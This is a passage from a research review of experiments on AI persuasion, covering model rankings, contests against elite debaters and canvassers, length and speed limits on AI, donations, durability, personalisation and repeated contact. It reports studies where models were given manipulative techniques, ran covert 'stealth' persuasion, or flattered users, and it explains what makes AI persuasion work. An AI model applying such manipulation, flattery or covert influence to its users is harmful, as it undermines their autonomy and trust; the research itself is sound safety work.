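For the second experiment, in November 2025, the researchers kept Grok 4 and replaced the other three models with newer ones. The experiment had 6,157 participants, and the model now always argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives each model's average effect over both issues and both directions of argument, with standard errors in brackets. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average.

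| Model | Yes/no measure (points) | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 0.58 (0.17) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 0.56 (0.08) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 0.52 (0.12) |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 0.41 (0.10) |

The standard errors are so large that the intervals for all four models overlap. But most of the width comes from differences between the issues and directions, which affected every model. Claude, for example, gained 31.4 points when it argued for the lower college fees and 7.1 when it argued against them. Grok came last on the yes/no measure in all four combinations of issue and direction, and Claude came first in three.

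The minimum wage results varied much less, so the models can be compared more precisely. Claude shifted opinion by 16.7 points and Grok by 10.7, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, though Claude's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 easily could be. On the five-point scale, which records more of each person's change in opinion, Claude and GPT-5 were practically level.

### Whether the newer models gained

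Comparing the averages of the first and second experiments can't show whether models became more persuasive, because their participants differed. In the first, a model arguing for lower fees also talked to people who already supported them and so couldn't be converted. In the second, it talked only to opponents, whose views could shift further but who may have been harder to persuade.

Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline. If only the audience had changed, the other models' leads over Grok should have stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it can be made from their results. The table uses the two arguments that appeared in both experiments.

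| Lead over Grok 4 (points) | For lower college fees | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6, then 12.3 | 3.2, then 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1, then 6.1 | 1.4, then 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2, then 3.4 | −1.0, then 3.8 |

All six leads grew, by an average of 4.2 points, with a rough interval from 0.6 to 7.9. This is some evidence that the newer models were more persuasive than the ones they replaced. The six increases are not independent, because a low result for Grok on an issue in November, due to chance, would have enlarged all three leads on that issue. The calculation also assumes that the change of audience affected every model equally and that xAI did not alter Grok 4 between August and November. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lighter, cheaper model than Google's best at the time, so the Gemini comparison reflects a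 move to a higher tier as well as a newer generation.

Even if the gain is real, general capability may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues cite Grok 4's score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, which was about double that of OpenAI's o3 from a few months earlier. Yet Grok was the least persuasive model in the second experiment and in most comparisons in the first. They also quote analysts who called Gemini 3 the largest advance in more than half a year, and it came third. The ranking doesn't support a connection between capability and persuasion, though four models are too few to rule one out. Changes in post-training between generations could explain the gain instead.

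### The prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT

The same model can also persuade much better or worse depending on its instructions. In both experiments, half the conversations used a prompt that only asked the model to persuade. The other half used the exact information prompt that had added 2.3 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
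|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 scored 9.4 points lower with the information prompt than with the plain prompt, a larger gap than the 6.9 points between the best and worst models in the overall ranking. It did worse with the information prompt on both issues and in both directions. In the second experiment, it was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. A ranking that averages the two prompts is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive GPT-5 could be with a well-chosen prompt.

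Averaged over all models, the information prompt had no clear advantage on the yes/no measure. On the five-point scale, it did slightly better on both issues in both experiments, by the equivalent of about 0.9 points on a 0–100 scale. None of these differences is convincing alone, but together they suggest that the conflict with the 2025 result is partly due to the choice of measure. The drop for GPT, however, appears on both measures.

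To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from the second experiment for ten persuasion strategies on a scale from 1 to 5. The information prompt raised GPT-5's rating for named sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8. Its rating for asking about the person's situation fell from 4.0 to 2.8, and its rating for urging practical steps, such as signing a petition, fell from 1.8 to 1.2. People whose conversations included such steps tended to be persuaded more, while sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion.

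GPT-5 may have become less persuasive because it stopped using other strategies that worked. But the researchers did not randomise the strategies, and a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already starting to agree. The same problem affects rebutting the participant's position, the strategy with the worst results, because a model has more to rebut when the participant keeps disagreeing.

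The finding on sources seems to contradict the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which claim density accounted for 90% of the differences in persuasiveness among versions of AI. They could both be right, because a rating of 5 for evidence doesn't distinguish a conversation with ten claims from one with forty. The researchers had also limited one version in the 2026 comparison to short, slow messages, and that version made far fewer claims than the others.

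GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did very well with the information prompt in 2025, so the explanation also can't be that OpenAI's models always respond badly to it. Something may have changed in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The issues may also matter, because Chen and colleagues tested two familiar American controversies, while the 2025 experiments covered 707 British policy stances, and people had probably heard fewer facts about many of those.

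### Other comparisons between generations

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google directly compared two generations of models. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), British participants either talked to a model or read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Google instructed the models to persuade people of a given position and provided manipulative techniques they could use. It then measured changes in belief and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

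Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but Google found no significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, but there was no sign that this made it more effective. In the same round of tests, Google's models did improve substantially at cybersecurity, where the number of hard challenges they could solve rose from 6 to 11 out of 12.

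The study was small, so it could have missed a real difference between models. It had 610 participants, 421 of them in the chatbot condition. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, and their answers had varied about as much as in other experiments on a 0–100 scale, Google would probably have missed a real difference of 2 points.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models, including ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. The researchers describe Opus 4.6, one of the newest, as consistently the best. But the average effect across the six models was 13.9 points on the 0–100 scale, lower than the about 15.5 points that GPT-4.5 and the March release of GPT-4o reached in 2025 when told to use facts. Both studies had British participants and used the same strategy, but the newer experiments covered only ten policies, which the debaters had chosen as the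 ones they could argue best, and the 2026 average includes older models. The two figures therefore can't show that progress has stopped, but a steep rise within a year should still have been visible.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models become more persuasive "as AI models get larger and more capable". The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as drawing on two years of testing. For cybersecurity, the report shows progress over that time, with the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rising from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. For persuasion, its evidence is again the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, presented as a graph of persuasiveness against training computation. The graph supports the claim about larger models, with the modest slope already described, but includes no measure of capability.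 The institute expects future gains to come more from better post-training than from larger models.

### Training a small model past GPT-4

An experiment published in October 2026 separates training from general capability more sharply. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because the original model refused requests to make a text more persuasive. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. In the last stage, preference optimisation, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had shifted its reader's opinion more.

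They then assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of the three stages, texts from GPT-4 or neutral texts. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny. The models' texts were tailored to the reader's background and values.

Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Preference optimisation added 0.03, with an interval of about −0.18 to 0.24, so its effect may have been zero or nearly as large as that of the previous stage. The preference pairs were also poor training material, because one argument may have won because its reader was easier to persuade, and all the pairs came from the collection that the model had just learned to imitate.

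GPT-4, a far larger and more capable model, did no better than the neutral texts. This fits the view that persuasiveness depends more on specific training than on general ability, but it is odd because even much weaker models changed people's opinions in the 2024 experiment on static messages. Dalmiere and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to beat the neutral texts, and they did not preregister the study. Their result also conflicts with the 2025 experiments, where training models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points on a 0–100 scale. One possible reason is that the 2025 models could already argue competently before that training, whereas the smaller model in Dalmiere and colleagues' study had just learned to write like a conspiracy website.

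## When AI met expert persuaders

Comparing models with each other can show whether they are improving, but not how they would do against skilled persuaders who have a reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues gave human persuaders a financial incentive. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a chat partner argued for a randomly chosen answer, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker picked it.

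Quiz takers picked the answer being argued for 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the case and 59.9% when a paid human did. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer but only 3.5 when it argued for the right one, probably because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The lead also shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last, as people learned to distrust Claude's arguments for wrong answers. DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the same humans.

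So one model could beat motivated people and another roughly matched them. But these people were ordinary online workers who hadn't been chosen for their skill, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

### The people AI had to beat

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems, human persuaders or a control chatbot. They released the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November.

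In three of the experiments, the researchers measured opinions on ten British policies, each stated with its drawbacks. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even if it costs taxpayers money and keeps an unelected head of state. Others covered immigration, assisted suicide, the pension age and a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. The researchers let the debaters vote on which policies they could argue best, then used those policies for everyone. They told the AI models to rely on facts and evidence, the most effective strategy in their 2025 experiments.

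The table shows the four groups of human persuaders. Effects and leads are in points on the 0–100 agreement scale, with 95% intervals.

| Group | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | Four days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
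| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The tournament winners came from a contest in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people over four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth. They then moved listeners 2.5 points further than random workers did, about as far as the canvassers, who had held a median of 10,000 professional conversations. Talent, practice and better pay may all have helped the winners. The debaters had competed for nearly nine years on average, and included four world champions and eleven continental champions.

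Debaters and tournament winners earned a larger bonus per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to AI. This gave them a direct financial reason to catch up with it, so they were probably trying to.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among listeners who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

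A group's average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the laypeople, tournament and debater groups. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's. But each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to identify an exceptional persuader reliably. If listeners' changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, even an average over 25 conversations would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers therefore used a method that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which is sensible but would also lower the estimate for someone who really was exceptional. The results make it unlikely that many people in these groups could match AI, but they are weaker evidence about whether the most persuasive person alive could.

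The paper also gives a lead of 6.0 points over the debaters, compared with 4.6 in the table. Both figures use the same debater conversations but compare them with different AI results. The 4.6 figure fits an AI effect of 12.9 points (8.3 plus 4.6). The 6.0 figure comes from an analysis that combines the first two experiments, where AI's average effect was 13.9 points. That extra point accounts for most of the gap between the two leads. It may reflect better models in the second experiment, since the experiments did not all use the same models, or it may be chance.

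### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both ends. To help the humans, they built a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 returning debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

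The debaters changed their style, writing 19% more words per message and making 1.6 more checkable factual claims per conversation. That is a 54% rise in claims, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

The researchers took away the AI's advantage in throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second. The researchers now gave some listeners a constrained AI, which waited 92 seconds on average before sending a reply with a target length of 51 words.

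Models are bad at hitting a word count, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for past misses:

new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

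With these limits, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Unconstrained AI beat constrained AI by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), although the models and their instructions to use evidence were otherwise the same. Conversations with both versions lasted about 6.5 turns, so listeners weren't simply giving up on the slower one.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the earlier analyses of task completion and claims, because the researchers randomly assigned the limit. Length and speed together produced about 4 points of AI's effect. In a typical conversation, unconstrained AI wrote around 1,900 words, compared with around 330 for constrained AI.

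### What another claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues think that extra text helps because it carries extra information. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. If each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, the value of a doubling follows from these figures:

doublings = log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 1.6

gain per doubling = 4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points

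On this curve, the thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 points and the thirty-eighth about 0.1. Another 4.2 points would take roughly 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, which would take about 25 minutes just to read at 240 words a minute, far longer than the typical 14-minute conversation. Returns from adding claims therefore diminish much as returns from model size do, and a model can't overcome the limit of a person's reading speed by writing faster.

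Two measurements can't establish the shape of a curve. But the researchers found that the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments.

The calculation also assumes that claims were the only cause, but the limits changed other things too. Listeners rated the constrained AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, on a 0–100 scale. They also felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the chat less (by 6.4), but found their partner more human (by 7.5). A minute and a half of silence between messages could put people off whatever the messages contained. To separate the possible causes, researchers could test long replies with few facts, and short replies without the delay.

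The coached debaters' results are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the constrained AI made 12, so at 2.6 points per doubling the AI should have won by about 3.6 points. It didn't win, and the interval rules out a lead of more than 1.6 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI (−0.1 to 3.0) with the constrained version included, and 0.9 points behind (−3.0 to 1.1) without it. The debaters may have picked better facts or answered objections more directly. Whatever they did helped, but not enough to match an AI that wrote six times as much.

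Schoenegger and colleagues found a different possible explanation for Claude's lead in their quiz, which was that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". When they compared several features of the text at once, only this one still helped to explain the lead, and the number of words did not. A quiz question with two answers needs less explanation than a pension policy, so confidence may matter more in a quiz. Neither study varied confidence directly.

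The information does not have to be true to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the share of accurate claims was higher for some models than for the human groups, and far lower for others.

### Money as well as opinions

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour can be unrelated, so an AI that beat experts at changing one would not necessarily beat them at changing the other. It had also found that packing a conversation with information works less well for getting people to act.

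The fourth experiment therefore offered people a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

In the revised paper, people donated 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus after talking to AI than after talking to the canvassers, or about 15 pence more per person. The June version put the gap at 10.8 points, with AI raising donations by 17.2 points over the control group and the canvassers raising them by 6.4. In that version, more people donated after talking to AI, and those who donated also gave more.

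Listeners rated AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six it wasn't instructed to use. They gave these ratings after the chat, so those who had come to like their partner may have rated it higher on everything, a problem that doesn't apply to the donation results.

The sums were tiny, though. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. The researchers had also just given participants the money, and the canvassers, who usually persuade people by talking, had to type. The experiment counters the objection that AI persuasion doesn't change behavior, but it doesn't refute Barnes's 2021 prediction that short conversations with an untrusted stranger shouldn't easily change important actions.

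### What remained months later

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers measured opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

| | Straight afterwards | 5–10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

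AI had a larger initial effect, and a larger share of it lasted. But its remaining lead of 1.5 points is about the size of the margins of error in the immediate comparisons, and follow-ups usually reach fewer people, so the lasting advantage may be smaller or larger than it looks. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after one month, so the new figures suggest that the effect keeps fading well after that.

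A 1.9-point effect from a single 14-minute chat half a year earlier would still be large for most political purposes. Campaigns would gain more by holding the conversation in the last week before a vote, because much more of the effect would remain on polling day.

### How far above human level?

On this task, AI did not level off near human ability. Its effect was about 13 to 14 points, roughly three times that of random laypeople and about 40% above that of the coached debaters, the most persuasive human group.

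With equal time and equal length, however, AI was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were the best people the researchers could find. Its superhuman result came from writing more words. The lead still matters, because a real campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. But the lead's dependence on length affects where it should carry over.

The AI's advantage might shrink in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly talk at around 150. Speaking would let a debater say about four times as much, and an AI couldn't talk much faster than that and still be understood. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments covered only text, and that people might do better by voice or face to face, where rapport may matter more. They also cite studies suggesting that the difference between speech and text could be small, including one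 in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same content in writing.

The listeners were also strangers to the persuader and were paid about £12 an hour to talk. Outside a study, few chatbots get 14 minutes of a voter's attention on the pension age. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a machine. People might reject arguments that they know come from AI, though the researchers cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

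### Should the lead grow with model size?

If AI beats expert persuaders because it writes more text in less time, there is little reason to expect a larger model to have a bigger advantage. Small models can also write 300-word replies, and they usually produce text faster than large ones. The number of claims a model makes depends heavily on its instructions and post-training, as the two releases of GPT-4o showed in 2025.

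Size could still help in other ways, since a larger model may know more true facts about an obscure policy or be better at choosing the three that matter to a particular listener. In 2025, larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones with identical chat training. If the number of claims is already near the limit of what people can read, further gains would have to come from choosing claims better. The debaters' results with so few claims suggest that this is possible.

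The 2026 experiments can't show whether persuasiveness keeps rising with scale, because the companies keep the sizes of the six models tested secret. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the most persuasive were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Opus 4.1 ranked near its successor and ahead of GPT-5.4, a later model from OpenAI, so the order seems to depend more on the developer than on the model's generation. Chen and colleagues also found a Claude model first and Grok last, with different listeners and issues, so Anthropic's post-training may make its models more persuasive, whether or not the company intends it.

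### Did persuasion come first?

The contest with the debaters gives a date for one kind of superhuman persuasion. Comparing that result with AI's general abilities at the time is one way to check the order Altman predicted.

One broad measure is the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 real projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent has to complete each one alone, to the standard a client would expect from a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments the same month.

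Claude Opus 4.6, the best persuader tested, could raise more money than professional fundraisers in a text chat, but it succeeded at only 4.17% of freelance jobs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Altman predicted that these abilities would arrive in this order.

AI may have reached this point even earlier. When told to use facts, GPT-4.5 moved British listeners by 15.5 points in the experiments that ended in May 2025. That is nearly twice the shift the debaters later achieved, though the policies were different. Nobody had yet organised a contest against experts, so the date of AI's first victory partly reflects when researchers tested it.

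General ability then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 set the best score on the index, 15.8%, in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for its successor. Mathematical ability rose even faster. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that OpenAI had posted the manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The LessWrong commenter who expected superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion was wrong about text chat, but only by a year or so.

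AI had still not surpassed humans in general intelligence. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on most of the freelance projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on samples of the institute's own work. But if scores keep rising at this pace, "well before" may mean a couple of years.

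The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a 14-minute typed conversation, with the topic chosen in advance and a listener already present, against hundreds of complete jobs. AI tends to master narrow tasks before broad ones, as it did with chess. A fairer comparison would give AI a canvasser's or campaign manager's whole job, including finding the right people, getting their attention and keeping their trust. By Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes this work, AI was still below the median professional in October 2026, and it remained an open question whether AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general.

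## Personal data, repeated contact and agents

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the AI knew little about the listener, had one conversation and tried only to change an opinion. A campaign manager, by contrast, can look up a voter, call more than once and ask for a donation. The results may therefore understate what the same models could do with personal data, repeated contact or the tools to run a campaign.

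### Facts about the listener

Two experiments with GPT-4 seem to disagree about whether using personal facts makes messages more persuasive. In the first, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), 8,587 Americans gave ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some people read a message based on one to nine of their own facts, some read one based on wrong facts about them, and some read one written without personal facts. A control group read nothing.

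| Message | Persuasive effect (points of agreement) |
|---|---|
| Written without personal facts | 6.2 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.8 |
| Tailored to wrong facts | 3.1 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Its P value of 0.226 implies that personalisation changed the effect by between −3.6 and 0.8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Using more facts didn't clearly help either.

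In the second experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, compared with a human opponent without this information.

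| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people, though many readers took it as the benefit of personalisation alone. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates that benefit. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but in their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced that result to a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%, so they may have helped a great deal or not at all.

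The kind of data doesn't explain the different results well, because both experiments gave GPT-4 similar demographic facts. The format may matter more. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to pick one argument, whereas a 200-word message has room for several. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the demographic facts changed which points GPT-4 raised, since its writing style stayed much the same.

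Much of the disagreement could also be noise, because only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Larger experiments suggest that personalisation helps only slightly, if at all. Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Generic messages, tailored messages and six-turn conversations all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. In much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that personalisation added 0.4 points.

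Psychological traits may be more useful than demographics for tailoring messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote effective messages about products, health and politics that were matched to people's personality, moral values or political orientation. Warnings may not protect people from such messages. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements, and the tailored versions kept a persuasive advantage.

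A better model might gain more from the same personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. They later wrote, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that they expected other experiments to find benefits from tailoring. But they also suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone, in which case no model would gain much from personal data.

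### What a conversation history could add

Two 50-year-old nurses who vote Labour might both oppose a higher pension age, one because of a bad back and the other because her father died at 66. A demographic profile would not show this difference, but a year of each woman's conversations with a chatbot could. The conversations could also show which arguments she has already rejected, whom she trusts and when she is worried about money.

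A model can learn some of this by asking during a single chat, so a history helps only if it reveals more than that. The model also has to draw the right conclusions from what it learns. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test in which language models play the people to be persuaded, models did better when they received an accurate profile, but had trouble working one out from the conversation. A specially trained 4-billion-parameter model was the best at this, ahead of the general-purpose models in the comparison, but its profiles were on average only 55% similar to the true ones. Size therefore seems to matter less than training here too, at least with simulated people.

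Trials with real people have so far found little benefit from memory. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people were 0.35 standard deviations less willing to take a chatbot's advice at the first session if it had a memory. Their willingness rose over later sessions, with no clear difference in rate between chatbots with and without memory. These chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone, though, and a persuader might use the same history more selectively.

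### Whether effects build up

People may come to trust a chatbot that has been useful before. Repetition can also make a claim seem truer, even to people who know the subject (the illusory truth effect). But effects fade between conversations, a persuader runs out of new arguments, and listeners may notice that it always argues for the same side.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second conversation working as well as the first. If each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* of the accumulated effect remains when the next one starts, the effect straight after a conversation levels off at

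*d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *r*)

In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views by 8.8 points, and 36% of that shift remained after a month. If each new conversation added another 8.8 points and the total kept fading at the same rate, the effect would level off at about 14 points with monthly conversations and 39 points with weekly ones. If later conversations only restored what had faded, the effect would never exceed 8.8 points, however often people talked to the model.

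The trials of repeated contact mostly measure trust and attachment rather than changes in opinion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal by adjusting the model's internal activity. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth session this gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, although most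 of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

After the month, people who had talked to the warm versions also believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. The effect seems to build up over repeated conversations, but the researchers measured the second group a month after its only conversation, so an initial effect could have faded.

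The chatbot in this trial ran on a 70-billion-parameter open model, far smaller than the frontier models of the time. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than the strongest setting. If attachment makes people easier to persuade, a developer could make a model more persuasive by adjusting its warmth, without making it larger.

Flattery can have a lasting effect too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the flattering AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral AI. The shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

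Trust in an AI may depend on how often it turns out to be right. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude often argued for wrong answers, and its lead over humans shrank as people learned to distrust it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that helped people identify fake news, using only items the AI had classified correctly. Over a month, people's agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while their accuracy without its help fell by 15.3%. The study had only 67 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests how a reliable assistant could gain influence over people who have stopped checking its answers.

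*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset that may help show whether opinions keep changing over repeated conversations. Italians discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks, and were asked after each session how much their opinion had changed. The final data cover 770 of the 2,644 people who registered. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked talking to AI, so a rising trend among them might not apply to everyone.

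*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the longest trial of persuasion itself, found no large build-up of effects from repeated contact. The covertly persuasive AI moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act, and success at changing opinions is a poor predictor of success at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page and submitted the form.

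In the first experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that chatted about something else. People also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, which tested methods for getting people to act, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points.

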